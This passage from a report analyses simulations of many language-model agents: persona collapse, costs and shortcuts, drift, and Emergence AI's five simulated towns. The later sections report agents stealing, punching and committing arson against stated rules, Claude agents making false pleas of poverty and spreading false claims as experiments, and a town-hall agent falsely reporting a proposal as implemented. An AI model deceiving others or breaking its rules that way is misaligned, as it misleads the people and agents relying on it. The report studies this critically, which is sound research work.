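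They embedded the text of each ten rounds and measured how far a conversation had moved from its first ten rounds using cosine distance, as the AIvilization study did for agents' profiles. They also used cosine distance to compare separate runs at the same point in time. A further measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many different meanings a stretch of text contains relative to its size.

In the last 500 rounds, the average distance from the start was only 0.19. Kong and colleagues compared Reddit discussions with simulated ones of the same length on the same six topics. The human discussions moved 0.14 farther from their starting points, and their Vendi score was 0.31 higher.

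The change within the simulated conversations was much smaller, with the Vendi score falling by 0.02 between the early and late rounds (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.038). The distance measure starts at zero and then levels off, so it can't be used to detect a fall from the initial variety. The evidence that these conversations stay narrow is therefore stronger than the evidence that they become narrower.

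Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of remedy, usually in three runs of 200 rounds per model. The table shows the main remedies.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 | Phi-4's vocabulary grew 36-fold, but its distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02 |
| Instructions to be diverse, or detailed personas | No consistent gain |
| Removing memory | More varied words, less varied meanings |
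| Mixing three models | No reliable gain |
| Using up to ten agents | Larger vocabulary, no consistent gain in meaning |
| Steering activations against excessive agreement | Agents complied less, but conversations stayed as narrow |
| Training that rewards variety | Runs differed more, because each repeated its own nonsense |
| Adding random material every 30 rounds | Meanings fluctuated but collapse continued |

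No remedy reliably increased variety within a conversation, though some helped individual models. With so few runs, the tests could easily have missed a modest benefit.

A single agent responding to its own earlier text levelled off in much the same way, so this kind of collapse may not require interaction. That limits what we can conclude from the study about agents influencing one another. Kong and colleagues suggest that the collapse happens because a model repeatedly reads and continues text like its own. Their analysis of Llama-3-8B is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. They found components that retrieve earlier sequences and make them more likely to recur, and this retrieval strengthened slightly over the conversation.

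### Whether mixing models helps

Bertalanič and Fortuna found that mixing model families helped. They fitted their formula to teams with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents and estimated the maximum number of effective answers a debate could produce, however many agents joined. This ceiling rose from about 1.8 to 2.9 for the arithmetic problems and from about 1.2 to 1.9 for the MMLU questions.

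This gain is real but small for a team of 30. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families classified how one sentence relates to another, and their errors were so correlated that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that the harms of homogenisation persisted in code generation, hiring and peer review, even with mixed model families. Random sampling changed scores and the form of the code without changing the agents' underlying consensus. Different families can evidently share many tendencies, so a designer should measure how correlated the models' choices are before counting them as separate opinions.

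### TerraLingua's attempt to sustain variety

*TerraLingua* (2026) tries to keep a population inventive by changing its world. Twenty agents start on a grid where food is scarce. They live for at most 100 time steps, can reproduce, and can leave behind pieces of text, called artifacts, that others can read, edit or destroy. Each agent has numerical personality traits, including openness, honesty and dominance. Its offspring inherit these traits with random changes, so the designers do not have to write new personas.

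The experiment compared eight versions of this world, each run five times for up to 3,000 steps. Another language model rated each artifact's novelty from 0 to 5 by comparing it with everything already written in that run. A separate complexity score combined measures of vocabulary, grammar and predictability.

| Version | Average length of run (steps) | Artifacts per agent | Share rated highly novel | Complexity |
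|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 | 0.21% | 0.68 |
| Prompt encourages creativity | 108 | 9.6 | 0.19% | 0.73 |
| Plentiful food and longer memory | 419 | 3.7 | 1.06% | 0.63 |
| Agents can't read artifacts | 2,251 | 3.3 | 0.12% | 0.60 |

Most artifacts in every version had a novelty score of zero. The standard world produced the deepest chains of artifacts building on earlier ones, with an average maximum depth of 175, compared with 102 when food was plentiful. *TerraLingua* interprets this as cumulative culture, but the standard runs lasted four times as long, which gave chains more time to grow. Longer runs also make high novelty scores harder to achieve, since each new artifact has more predecessors to differ from.

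In the clearest comparison, agents could write artifacts but not read them. Those runs lasted longer than the standard ones, but their chains were shallow and their artifacts simpler. Lasting, readable texts seem to help agents build on earlier ideas. The evidence that inherited personalities help is weaker, because removing them left average complexity at 0.68. None of these measures shows whether agents alive at the same time behaved more differently from one another.

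### Control over a uniform population

A uniform population is probably easier to steer with one directive, since wording that works on one agent should work on most others. This is an inference from results such as the 72% agreement when agents were rewarded for matching. Testing it would require giving the same directive to a uniform population and a varied one.

The same uniformity can cause many agents to make the same error at once. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 5% chance of misreading a directive. If their errors are independent, about 50 agents will misread it in each run, and rarely more than 65. If they always err together, all 1,000 will misread it in 5% of runs and none will in the rest. The average is 50 in both cases, so comparing averages alone won't reveal the risk of every agent failing at once.

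The creativity prompt in *TerraLingua* shows how one instruction can harm a whole population. The agents wrote more artifacts, as the prompt encouraged, but largely neglected food and reproduction. Although the agents had different personality traits, their populations died out after an average of 108 steps, barely longer than one agent's maximum lifespan. Attributing the collapse to their shared model is an inference, because *TerraLingua* did not repeat the test with a mixture of models.

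Directives that require agents to spread out are harder for a uniform population to follow. If a town has ten broken bridges and every agent is told to "choose a bridge that others will neglect", many may choose the same one. Ordinary code can avoid this by drawing lots and telling each agent which bridge to repair. This reliably produces variety, but the division of labour is no longer emergent.

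A small trial can reveal part of the risk. Bertalanič and Fortuna used teams of two, three and five Qwen agents to predict the effective size of teams of up to 30, with an average error of 5.5%. Their trials used test questions, so a designer would need to repeat them with the actual directive and several wordings of it. Bertalanič and Fortuna did not test whether such predictions hold for thousands of agents.

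## What large populations cost and how the cost is cut

A designer who wants to know how a directive affects thousands of agents has to simulate them all, usually many times. Each decision can require a call to a language model, so the designer must either pay a provider or supply the hardware and time to run the model.

### The arithmetic of a run

With a commercial model, the bill for one run is

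cost = agents × decisions per agent × tokens per decision × price per token

Suppose 1,000 agents each make 100 calls per simulated day, and each call uses 2,000 tokens. That is 200 million tokens a day. Prices differ widely between models, but at an assumed $1 per million tokens, a simulated day costs $200 and a simulated month costs $6,000. With a million agents, the month would cost $6 million.

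The token count includes both the prompt and the reply, and the prompt is usually much longer. In *Affordable Generative Agents*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a three-agent version of Smallville for two game days, using 4.2 million prompt tokens and 0.3 million reply tokens. Even if a reply token cost five times as much as a prompt token, the prompts would account for nearly three-quarters of the bill. Most of the money therefore goes on resending the agent's persona, memories and surroundings to the model for every decision.

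The full town of 25 agents used 25.4 million tokens in two game days, which would cost about $25 at the assumed price. The original Smallville experiment cost thousands of dollars, and only part of the difference is due to cheaper tokens. OpenAI charged about $2 per million tokens for gpt-3.5-turbo in early 2023, so a run of this size would have cost about $50 even then. Yu and colleagues describe the thousands of dollars as the cost of the entire study, which may have included development and failed attempts.

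### Why cost can outgrow the population

Under the formula, cost can grow faster than the number of agents, because each decision can use more tokens as memories lengthen, and agents can make more decisions as they meet more partners.

Suppose each call adds 50 tokens to an agent's memory, and the program puts the whole memory into every prompt. The model then reads about 250,000 tokens of memory over 100 calls and about 25 million over 1,000 calls, so ten times the calls require 100 times the tokens. Retrieving only a few memories, as Smallville does, prevents this growth.

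The number of conversations can also grow faster than the population. There are 300 possible pairs among 25 agents and 499,500 among 1,000. If every pair talked once a day, a population 40 times as large would hold 1,665 times as many conversations. Token use also grows faster than the group in the majority-following experiments, in which every agent read a list of all the others' opinions. Doubling the group doubles both the number of prompts and the length of each list, so the lists use four times as many tokens in total.

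Whether this happens depends on the design. In a Reddit simulation on four graphics processors (GPUs), *OASIS* needed 0.83 minutes per time step for 1,000 agents and 15 minutes for 10,000. Ten times as many agents took 18 times as long, although they wrote only about 11 times as many new comments. In Yu and colleagues' runs of the original Smallville program, by contrast, tokens per agent fell from 1.5 million with three agents to 1.0 million with 25. The three agents all spend time at the same café, so they may have talked more than the average resident of the 25-agent town.

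### What the largest simulations needed

Many large simulations run open models on the researchers' own GPUs. *A Parallelized Framework for Simulating Large-Scale LLM Agents with Realistic Environments* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured the speed of AgentSociety, the simulated city used in the basic-income and hurricane experiments. *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (2026) tests what one researcher can run at home.

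| Simulation | Agents | Hardware | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville | 25 | Commercial model | Several days for two game days |
| AgentSociety | 30,000 | 24 A800 GPUs | 252 seconds for five simulated minutes |
| OASIS | About one million | 24 A100 GPUs | 60 time steps within a week |
| Agentopia, reduced version | 5 | One consumer GPU | Up to one simulated year |

AgentSociety's 30,000 agents ran slightly faster than real time on a small model with about 7 billion parameters. Each agent made about one call per round of five simulated minutes, with an average of 348 tokens in the prompt and 62 in the reply. At that rate, a simulated day takes 20 hours and uses about 3.5 billion tokens. This would cost about $3,500 at $1 per million tokens.

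The result depended on choosing the settings carefully. The program divides the agents into groups that share network connections. With eight groups, a round took 252 seconds. With four, it took 327 seconds, which is slower than real time. With 16, the run failed because too many requests to the model failed.

The agents also communicated very little. In the eight-group test, the program recorded about 71 uses of the messaging system per round, or fewer than one for every 400 agents. The test shows that many agents can act side by side at this speed, but it is weak evidence about populations whose agents talk constantly.

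*OASIS* reached a million agents partly by leaving most of them idle. Each ordinary agent had a 1% chance of being active at each of the 60 time steps, while the 196 agents with large followings had a 10% chance. If activation was independent at each step, about 55% of the ordinary agents were never active, so they could still be part of an audience but couldn't pass anything on.

The simulation environment can limit population size, as can the price of tokens. When Altera ran more than 1,000 agents in *Project Sid*, the Minecraft server was overloaded and agents became unresponsive at times. Altera therefore based its analysis of culture and religion on a run with 500 agents. Such stalls can distort a test of steering, because a stalled agent looks like one that ignored a steering message.

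GPU memory sets another limit. In tests reported in *ScaleSim* (2026), an H100 GPU could hold the working data of only about 125 agents at once. Since only about a fifth of the agents were active at a time, the program could move the others' data out of GPU memory and bring it back when needed. Better timing of these moves made the simulation up to 1.73 times as fast. Moving data this way need not reduce accuracy, because it doesn't shorten the prompts or replace the model.

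The original Agentopia simulated 100 agents for ten years with a very large model. The home version used five agents and a model with 8 billion parameters. Two of its three runs completed all 52 weeks, and the third completed 50 before reaching the limit on how much text the model could process at once.

### Reusing plans and shortening memories

Much of what agents do is routine. In Smallville, the model works out afresh how an agent will wash, dress and leave the house every morning. Yu and colleagues save such plans and reuse them:

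1. The model writes a plan, such as "Klaus is waking up and completing his morning routine."
2. The program converts it into an embedding and compares it with stored plans. A cosine similarity above 0.97 counts as a match.
3. It checks that the objects the stored plan needs are present and in the right state.
4. If they are, the agent carries out the stored actions. Otherwise, the model breaks the plan down into new actions, and the program stores them if they work.

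Yu and colleagues also shortened the prompts for conversations. Smallville retrieves 30 to 45 events for each conversation, about 2,000 tokens. Yu and colleagues replaced these with about 100 tokens that summarise past events and describe the relationship, for example as "acquaintances" with a "friendly" feeling.

| Version | Tokens used, compared with the original |
|---|---|
| Three agents, reused plans only | 40.2% |
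| Three agents, short social memory only | 58.6% |
| Three agents, both | 31.1% |
| 25 agents, both | 42.7% |

The saving was smaller in the larger town. Agents there met more often, so they reacted and reflected more, and Yu and colleagues had left those parts of the program unchanged. In a household simulation with one agent and no conversations, token use fell to 3.4% of the original.

They found no clear loss of quality. GPT-4 rated how human the agents seemed on a five-point scale, and the scores barely changed for activities (3.21 against 3.13) or dialogue (4.01 against 3.97). In the household simulation, the share of tasks that a language model judged successful went from 87% to 85%, within the reported variation. None of these tests checks whether the summaries left out details that an agent later needed.

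The savings also come only after the program has stored plans from several runs, so the percentages leave out part of the initial cost, and a designer who runs a town once would save less.

Reuse can also hide the effect of an intervention. If a designer tells the town to save water but the model still writes "Klaus is completing his morning routine", the program will match it to an old plan and Klaus will wash exactly as before. A directive that changes the wording of the plan takes effect, but one that should change how an agent carries out a familiar plan may not. The designer should therefore build separate stores of plans for runs with and without the directive.

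Yu and colleagues noticed that even the original agents eventually stopped producing new kinds of activity over repeated runs, so they added randomly chosen memories to the prompts. After one such prompt included an idle toilet, the agent Isabella decided to clean it before her party. The added memories widened the range of activities and raised average token use only from 1.42 to 1.48 million.

Kaiya, Naim and colleagues (2023), in *Lyfe Agents*, cut costs by having agents make fewer high-level decisions. Once the model chooses an option such as "talk", the agent sticks with it until a simple check ends it, for instance when the conversation becomes repetitive. The program also keeps a running summary of events that matter to the agent's goal, groups and condenses older memories, and deletes old ones that closely resemble new ones.

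They report a cost of $0.50 per agent per hour of real time, compared with an estimated $25 for Smallville. The $25 estimate assumes that one Smallville run cost $2,000 and that the game ran ten times faster than real time. At that speed, Yu and colleagues' token count implies about 320,000 tokens per agent per real hour. These would cost about $0.64 at $2 per million tokens, so the fifty-fold saving may come almost entirely from the assumed $2,000.

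In a murder mystery that Kaiya and colleagues ran with nine agents, the police officer named the culprit more than 60% of the time after 15 minutes. Shorter, more selective memory helped in this task, since success fell sharply when they removed the running summary or replaced the memory system with a plain list. Having agents choose an option at every step cost more and did not improve results.

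The agents did worse on a harder task, in which a sick agent needed a doctor to recognise her illness and a gardener to realise that her plant could treat it. The gardener made the connection in only two of seven trials. The experiment had no comparison with agents that kept all their memories, so the result doesn't show whether forgetting caused the failures.

### One answer for a group of similar agents

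Agents with the same relevant characteristics can share calls to the model. Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, did this for 8.4 million agents representing New York City during the COVID-19 pandemic. They used AgentTorch, a framework for very large agent-based models, and called each group an archetype. The method has three steps:

1. The program groups agents by characteristics such as age, gender and income.
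2. For each group, it gives the model the same prompt several times. The prompt describes a typical member, recent infections and any government payment, and requests a yes or no on whether this person will go to work or isolate at home.
3. The share of "yes" answers becomes a probability, and every agent in the group makes its own random draw from it.

If two of three answers are "yes", each agent in the group has a 67% chance of working, so members of the same group can still act differently. One weekly decision for the whole city needed about 400 calls. The method took 95% less running time than making one call per agent.

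Random draws restore only part of the lost variety. Three answers can give only four probabilities: 0, 33%, 67% or 100%. If the model would say "yes" 90% of the time, there is a 73% chance that all three answers are "yes", and then everyone in the group goes to work. The whole group also shares any error in the estimate. A group that relies on three answers counts as only about three independent agents under the formula for the effective number of agents, however large the group is. The whole city would count as about 400 if the groups were of equal size.

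Chopra and colleagues compared three kinds of agent, with at most 300 calls to the model per time step. The table gives mean squared errors in forecasts, so lower values are better.

| Type of agent | Agents simulated | Error for unemployment | Error for infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypes | 8.4 million | 24.6 | 95 |
| Hand-written rules | 8.4 million | 41.1 | 2,915 |
| One call per agent | 300 | 57.0 | 4,312 |

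Archetypes did best by a wide margin, but each individually prompted agent had to stand for 28,000 people, which is a very coarse way to model an epidemic. The test shows that archetypes are a good use of 300 calls. How much accuracy they lose compared with 8.4 million agents that each have their own call remains unknown, because nobody could afford to run that simulation.

In a separate test, the agents' willingness to work correlated over time with official employment data in only three of the city's five boroughs. Collecting more answers per group improved the results with GPT-3.5, so some of the error came from making too few calls.

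Archetypes suit interventions that reach everyone through the prompt. When Chopra and colleagues added 30 weeks to the stated length of the pandemic, agents became less willing to isolate and infections rose. Archetypes suit planted messages poorly, because agents in a group share a prompt that includes no personal memories or conversations, so an agent told a rumour could not remember it or pass it on.

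Guan and colleagues combined several cost-cutting methods to simulate a billion agents. Their program uses small models trained to imitate a larger one, reuses stored responses to repeated prompts, and sends only complex decisions to the full model. Reusing stored responses risks reducing variety more than using archetypes does, because every agent with the same prompt receives the same answer, with no new random draw.

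### A few language-model agents among many simple ones

On social networks, a small number of users write most of what others read. A hybrid population uses a language model to control these users and simple rules to control the rest. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a population for three American social movements, using results from an earlier study by Mou and colleagues. Each simulation had 1,000 users based on real people. A language model controlled the 300 core users, and the other 700 were ordinary users whose attitude was a single number.

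At each step, the program scores the attitude in a core user's message and copies the score to that user's stand-in in the rule-based model. Ordinary users then adjust their own scores. Under one common kind of rule, they move towards others' views only if those views are close enough to their own.

| Movement | Correlation with real opinion, best rules alone | Correlation with real opinion, best hybrid |
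|---|---|---|
| MeToo | 0.483 | 0.724 |
| Roe v. Wade | 0.733 | 0.758 |
| Black Lives Matter | 0.448 | 0.605 |

Adding core users improved the correlation in all 15 combinations of movement and rule. The choice of rule still mattered, since one hybrid's correlation was only 0.427 for Roe v. Wade, far below those of the best rules alone. The table's results also favour both methods, because the best version of each was picked after the results were known. Without a simulation in which all 1,000 users had a language model, the table doesn't show how much accuracy was lost by using the hybrid.

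The saving grows with the population. With 300 core users, adding ordinary users barely increased the running time until there were millions of them, and accuracy fell only slightly. *GASim* (2026) shows that a few core users can account for much of the remaining running time. It simulated 10,000 agents, 100 of them with a language model, and cut the running time from 6.69 to 0.67 hours. Faster updates for the 9,900 ordinary agents saved only about 1.4 hours. Most of the rest of the saving probably came from storing and retrieving the core agents' memories without calling the model.

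Core users may also be less varied than they seem. Their stance (support, neutral or oppose) matched the real person's 90% to 97% of the time. But the F1 score, which also falls when a model misses rare stances, was only 0.34 to 0.37. If the score gives the three stances equal weight, a model that assigned everyone the same stance and was right 97% of the time would score about 0.33. The simulation may therefore have failed to reproduce most of the dissenters, a loss of variety similar to persona collapse.

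For steering, the main limitation is that ordinary users respond to core users but can never influence them. A designer can test what happens when prominent accounts adopt a message, but not whether a committed minority of ordinary users could win those accounts over.

### Cheaper tokens and the price of evidence

Tokens are now cheap enough that cost is no longer much of a limit for a town the size of Smallville, but it still limits simulations of large populations whose agents generate a lot of text. At $1 per million tokens, twenty two-day runs of Smallville, ten with a directive and ten without, would cost about $500. The same comparison for one simulated day of AgentSociety's 30,000 agents would cost about $70,000, or take 17 days on its 24 GPUs. A 90% drop in the token price would save nothing if agents used ten times as many tokens.

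A lower price also doesn't speed up a conversation in which each agent must wait for the other's reply, let a game server handle more players, or make a home computer faster. Van Duijn and colleagues warn readers that running even three Smallville-style agents is computationally demanding.

High costs weaken the evidence for control because researchers tend to repeat their largest simulations least. Altera repeated its small village and tax experiments but not its 500-agent run. *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* compared two set-ups with one run each and acknowledges that this design can't support causal claims.

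Repeated runs can also show how much a result varies. In Yu and colleagues' cheaper version of Smallville, between 4 and 12 agents learned of Sam's candidacy in each run. The original figure of 8 is in the middle of that range, but a designer who ran the simulation only once could have got 4 or 12 and attributed it to how Sam campaigned.

With a fixed budget, several small runs often give a more precise estimate than one large one. If the correlation between agents' choices within a run is 0.1, a run with 1,000 agents gives about as much information as 10 independent agents. Ten separate runs with 100 agents each use roughly the same number of tokens and give about as much information as 92 independent agents. Results from small samples fluctuate more, as *GenSim* (2024) found by repeating a simulation of users' ratings ten times at each of four sample sizes. Averaging over repeated runs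 reduces this fluctuation.

Many small runs can estimate an effect precisely, but the effect may not hold in larger populations. In the naming game, some populations settled on a different word once they grew beyond a few agents, and no number of three-agent runs would have revealed this. A designer therefore needs at least a few large runs to check estimates made from small ones.

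## Drift and breakdown in long runs

Drift is a gradual change in an agent's or a population's behaviour that no one instructed. Because drift takes time to appear, a run that is too short can mislead a designer, just as one with too few agents can. A long run gives errors more chances to enter memory, profiles more chances to change, and agents more chances to benefit from breaking a rule.

### Errors that become memories

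*Project Sid* describes an agent that, when asked what it is eating, names a meal that doesn't exist. If later prompts include this answer, the model chooses actions as if the agent had eaten, and the agent may starve without looking for food. In the paper's pickaxe example, the false belief forms in another agent's memory, because Bob makes plans based on a promise Abby doesn't keep.

Even when errors like these are rare, they can accumulate. If one call in 1,000 adds a false memory and an agent makes 100 calls a day, the chance of at least one false memory is about 10% after a day and 78% after 15 days. Most will do no harm because the program never retrieves them. The dangerous ones concern subjects the agents keep returning to, especially where each retrieval makes the next one more likely, as in Smallville.

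Agents can stop an error by checking it against the world. Bob, for example, can look in his inventory and see that he has no pickaxe. This is harder when the official record is wrong too. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town whose agents were dying and proposed creating a new member called Lux. A separate language-model agent that ran the town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux was never created. The survivors spent several days preparing for the arrival. They adopted a welcome protocol, published a letter to Lux and registered a software tool under its name. Every prompt listed the residents without Lux, but the agents could take that to mean that Lux was still on the way.

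### Profiles rewritten by experience

In AIvilization, a model keeps rewriting the agents' profiles, which also change over a long run. Fan and colleagues found that the average similarity was 0.238 between successive versions of a profile and 0.103 between versions four steps apart. The average distance between an agent's early and late profiles was 0.891 out of a possible 1. Taken literally, these figures mean that an agent keeps almost nothing of its earlier profile after four updates.

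The values are so extreme because the measure compares spelling, not meaning. Here is a simplified version that counts sequences of three characters, including spaces:

| Compared with "She trusts Tom" | Meaning | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| She distrusts Tom | Opposite | 0.75 |
| Tom is a reliable friend | Similar | 0.06 |

A model that rewrites an agent's profile will often rephrase it, and the diary in the profile should change with every rewrite. An agent with a stable character could therefore get very low similarity scores.

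The wording changes quickly at first, but then the similarity stops falling. If every rewrite kept 23.8% of the remaining similarity, the figure after four rewrites would be 0.238⁴, or about 0.003. It was 0.103, and the early-to-late distance of 0.891 corresponds to a similarity of 0.109. The remaining similarity could come from the agent's character, or from the field names and ordinary words that any two profiles share. Comparing the profiles of different agents would help to tell, because if those also scored about 0.1, the remaining similarity would be no evidence of a lasting character. A designer could also check whether a persona has survived by asking the agent the same questions early and late in the run.

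### Five worlds with the same rules

In May 2026, the company Emergence AI published a comparison of five simulated towns that each ran for 15 days. Each town had ten agents with jobs such as risk researcher, conflict mediator and community anchor. The agents had more than 40 places to visit, over 120 tools, and live real-world weather and news. Four of the towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four.

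The population has no common goal, but its members have to stay alive. An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies when its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, and each agent starts with three. To earn more, agents present their achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. Stealing is quicker, since a thief takes all of the victim's credits, up to ten. The written rules forbid theft, violence and arson, but the tools for stealing, punching and burning still work for any agent close enough to the target.

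The crimes and deaths in the table come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's first report, and the voting records come from the company's longer paper by Akkil and colleagues.

| World | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini | 683 | 10 | Moderate activity, 55–85% in favour |
| Grok | 183 | 0, after about 4 days | Few proposals |
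| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within 7 days | No votes |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | Most active, with the most disagreement |

The company's two accounts don't fully agree. Akkil and colleagues count 237 violations in the mixed world, while the other account gives 352, and they do not explain the difference. They also give one agent's arsons as 28 in one place and 56 in another. The figures are therefore less exact than they look, although the worlds rank in the same order by number of crimes whichever count is right.

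Claude's 98% is the share of votes in favour, although Gizmodo's *Researchers put AI models in charge of a simulated society* presents it as the share of proposals that passed. A proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its author had supported it, so up to three opponents might never have voted, which probably inflates the figure. Still, only about seven of the 332 votes were against, and real opposition would have produced more early ones.

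### Obeying the rules and staying alive

The four single-model worlds include every combination of obedience and survival. Claude's agents obeyed the rules against crime and survived, while GPT's almost always obeyed them and died. Gemini's agents broke them constantly and survived, and Grok's broke them and died.

Gemini's and Grok's agents broke the rules about equally often, although Grok's population died out and Gemini's lost nobody. Gemini's ten agents committed 683 crimes over 15 days, or 4.6 per agent per day. Grok's committed 183 over four days, which is also about 4.6 per agent per day if all ten lived that long, and more if some died earlier. As a share of all actions, violations were slightly more common among Gemini's agents (5.3%) than among Grok's (4.6%). News coverage nonetheless tended to conflate crime with extinction. The headline of Angelo's *Researchers let AI models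 run a simulated society* (2026), in Fortune, pairs Grok's crimes with its extinction, as if one had led to the other.

Crime may still have contributed to the deaths in Grok's world. Theft only moves credits from one agent to another, but a fire closes a building for four hours. Agents can recharge only at home, so a fire there could stop an agent from recharging in time. Akkil and colleagues do not give a cause for each death.

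According to Emergence AI, the GPT agents died because they failed to take the actions needed to survive. They also cast no votes, although there were proposals to vote on. A designer who judged lawfulness only by crime would rank this world second best of the five.

Counting crimes also makes shrinking populations look better, since dead agents commit none. In the mixed world, the total levelled off around the time that seven agents had died. The deaths are a simpler explanation than the one Akkil and colleagues suggest, which is that the population may have developed some restraint. Two agents had committed 91% of the violations in that world, so the total would level off if those two died or stopped. Dividing each day's crimes by the number of agents alive that day would partly correct for the deaths.

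The paper's labels make the distinction even less clear. It defines "collapse" as having fewer than half of the starting agents still operating before the end of the run. The GPT and mixed worlds both meet this definition, but Akkil and colleagues label the mixed world "complexity" and the GPT world "dysfunction", although their definition of dysfunction requires an intact population.

### What changed with time

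The early rule-breaking in Grok's world is poor evidence of drift, because a one-day test would have caught it. According to the log, one agent punched another within hours of the start, and the first theft followed 73 minutes later. By the end of the first day, five of the ten agents had broken a rule. This doesn't fit the researchers' view, reported in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026), that agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities.

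Gemini's world is a better candidate for drift. Akkil and colleagues had another language model check all 70,489 logged actions for violations. This checker flagged about 37 actions a day in Gemini's world over the first eight dates in the log and 80 a day over the last nine. The flags overstate the number of crimes because the checker also counted failed attempts and mentions. But violations became about twice as frequent, unless the checker overcounted more as the run went on.

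In Claude's world, the checking model flagged no actions on the first nine dates and 29 on the last eight, all for deception. Akkil and colleagues compared the claims with the record of every agent's credits and confirmed 18 false pleas of poverty. In a typical one, an agent with credits to spend told others that it had none left and would shut down unless someone sent it one. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because each prompt includes the agent's current balance. The other 11 flags were for announced experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how the rest would respond.

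A nine-day test of this population would have found no crime or flagged deception. The change is still small, because the 29 flags come from only about six episodes. The checking model counted a plea to five agents as five actions. Claude's world had the most confirmed deception, but it also ran longer than some others. Grok's agents had four confirmed cases in about four days, nearly the same daily rate.

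The false pleas may have worked because most of the other agents were generous. This kind of cheating is harder to prevent than theft. Akkil and colleagues recommend putting limits into the code, so that forbidden actions fail. A designer can disable the arson tool that way, but agents need to be able to ask for help, and the program can't block false requests without checking their content.

This audit was necessary because the checking model made many mistakes. In the mixed world, the audit confirmed only 12 of the model's 28 deception flags. Seven were wrong, and nine concerned stories that no record could confirm or refute. Some of the flagged statements were accurate reports that another agent had stolen credits or burned a building, so an automatic system that punished every flag would have punished agents for reporting crimes.

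### Claude agents among other models

In its first report, Emergence AI highlighted that Claude agents, which had been peaceful among themselves, took up intimidation and theft when they lived with other models in the mixed world. The company suggested that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their neighbours.

The paper reports that two agents in the mixed world, Lovely and Kade, ran on Claude and together took 8,168 actions. Lovely broke no rules, and Kade broke three, all in one episode. By day 10, a Gemini agent called Flora had burned down Kade's home and twice set fire to the public library. Kade threatened Flora and then stole credits from it twice.

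The same character had broken no rules in 1,826 actions in Claude's own world. At its mixed-world rate of three violations in 4,122 actions, it would have averaged 1.3 violations there, with about a one-in-four chance of committing none. This estimate treats the three violations as independent, although they were one response to one provocation. The nine other agents in Claude's world also committed no crimes, so chance is probably not the whole explanation.

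It also isn't clear that Kade learned anything from its neighbours. An agent that had adopted theft as a normal way to get credits would probably have stolen from bystanders too, but Kade targeted only the agent that had burned its home. Nobody burned Kade's home in Claude's world. Burning an agent's home in an all-Claude town would test whether that provocation is enough to prompt theft without other models around.

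Grok's agents changed far more, and for the better. These are the shares of actions that broke a rule:

| Model | In its own world | In the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues suggest that the mostly law-abiding majority restrained the Grok agents. This is plausible, since agents in the Grok-only world often punched back when punched, which set off long chains of retaliation. In the mixed world, the victim usually ran on another model and may have been less likely to retaliate.

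The models' violation rates in the mixed world also partly reflect which characters they received. In Grok's own world, Grok ran all ten characters, including a conflict mediator whose description recommends "physical confrontations" and a resource strategist who may "destabilize rivals". In the mixed world, Gemini ran both of those characters, while Grok ran the scientist, the engineer and the intelligence specialist. The intelligence specialist, whose description includes "Take what you can", committed nine of Grok's ten violations. One of Claude's two characters was the community anchor, described as the city's conscience. Roytburg and Ippolito avoided this problem in their social networks by rotating personas between models, and researchers could do the same with these ten characters.

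### How far to trust the comparison

Emergence AI states that it ran each configuration several times, and that the numbers varied but the general character of each world stayed the same. It published figures from one representative run of each, without the number of runs or the size of the variation. Several runs are better than one, but outsiders can't calculate whether, say, the gap between 683 and 352 crimes is larger than the usual difference between two runs of the same world. Akkil and colleagues make no statistical claims about which model is better.

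With only ten agents, one unusual character can also change a whole town's result. If Flora had died on day 3, the mixed world would have had barely half as many violations, even if nobody else had acted differently.

A more serious objection is that the designers made crime easy and sometimes attractive. Agents have a need called influence, and the prompt lists ways to restore it, including getting proposals accepted, writing blog posts, and asserting dominance by punching or intimidating others. The prompt then reminds agents that violence is criminal. The description of the arson tool allows for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". The prompt also urges agents to act instead of just talking and observing.

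Akkil and colleagues reply that these tools exist to create genuine moral dilemmas. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison between models, because all of them faced the same temptations and Claude's agents resisted the criminal ones for 15 days. But it doesn't help estimate how much crime agents would commit in an ordinary workplace, where no prompt would describe punching someone as a way to gain influence.

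It is also unclear how plainly the rules were stated. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the explicit prohibitions, but elsewhere describe it as questionable conduct that breaks no explicit rule. The five articles of the starting constitution don't mention theft, violence or arson, so those bans appeared only in short remarks in the prompt and tool descriptions. Some agents may have broken rules that got little emphasis in the text they received.

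The choice of models also limits the results. To save money, Emergence AI mostly used cheaper variants instead of each company's best model, and newer models have since replaced all four. Akkil and colleagues describe the four as matched by cost, but Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-range model, while Flash and mini are small, fast models, and the Grok version ran without extended reasoning. Claude's success may therefore be partly due to a more capable model, as well as to its training in good conduct. Capability matters especially for survival, because agents had to find the right tools among more than 120 and plan several days ahead.

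Finally, the company was reporting on its own platform. It concludes that AI systems need formally verified safety architectures, and as a seller of AI systems it may have a commercial interest in that recommendation. But it published the prompts, including parts that critics can use to criticise it, and the later paper corrects the impression that Claude's agents as a group turned to crime. Akkil and colleagues also commit to releasing the logs, which would let other researchers recount the violations.

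### A second season with planted shocks

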